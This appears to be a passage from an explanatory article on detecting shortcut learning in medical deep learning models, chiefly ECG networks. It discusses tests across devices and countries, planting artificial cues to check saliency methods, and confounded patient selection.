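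$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

Within either device alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because everyone has the same score. Results for separate devices can therefore help show whether a network relies on recognising the machine. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* reports similar performance across types of ECG hardware, which is good evidence that its network does not rely mainly on this cue.

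Bender and colleagues' study also contains a test of this kind, although they present it mainly as a study of explanations. The network had learned from Brazilian ECGs, yet it missed only 16 of the 200 Chinese recordings with atrial fibrillation. A cue specific to Brazilian machines or clinics could hardly have produced that result. The network's accuracy abroad is therefore stronger evidence against such local cues than its saliency maps are. But the test would not detect a cue that occurs in all three countries, such as a fast heart rate in people with fibrillation.

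The equivalent test for identification uses recordings from another day, on which EDITH's accuracy also fell. A change in the person's heart, the electrodes or the device could have caused the fall. Recording the same people twice on one day, with the electrodes removed and reattached in between, would isolate the effect of electrode placement.

Researchers can also break a suspected link during training. In median beats, each wave appears in nearly the same place every time, so a network could rely on position instead of finding the waves. To prevent this, Hicks and colleagues shifted each training beat by a random amount of up to 40 ms in either direction. Few studies that claim a network learned the waves have taken this simple precaution.

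### Planting a cue

It is not always certain which cues are present in natural data, so researchers can plant a known cue to check whether an explanation method finds it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the PTB-XL recordings labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, then trained a network on the altered data.

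To find the cue, they grouped the saliency maps by similarity, hoping that maps showing a shortcut would stand apart. The altered recordings formed a clear group but did not look like outliers, probably because the cue was so common that the network normally relied on it. A search for unusual maps could therefore miss the shortcuts a network uses most. Grouping the network's internal units worked better and revealed an unusual cluster that responded to the planted signal. Sorting the recordings of one diagnosis by the units that mattered most also exposed the cue.

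Researchers can measure how much a network relies on a planted cue by adding the cue to every test example, whatever the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration, using photographs of skin. They added a black border, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the training pictures of melanoma. One of their networks was 87% accurate on clean test pictures and 28% accurate when every test picture had the border. Its false-alarm rate for melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

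Researchers can also plant cues without altering any signal, by choosing which patients to include. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* did this with ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained to predict whether patients were White had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the groups contained equal shares of men and women. As the researchers made one group more male and the other more female, the AUROC rose towards 0.84, the level a network reached when predicting sex itself. Increasing the imbalance in steps shows how strong a link has to be before a network uses it. The same design would work for ECG devices or heart rates.

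A block of constant voltage is easy to spot because no heart produces it. Planting the blunted R peak from the filter example would be a harder test. One network would be trained on data in which the smoothing appears mostly in people with hypertrophy, and another on data in which it appears at random. Cardiologists would judge the maps of both networks without being told which was which. If they found both sets equally convincing, their approval would not rule out a shortcut inside the QRS complex.
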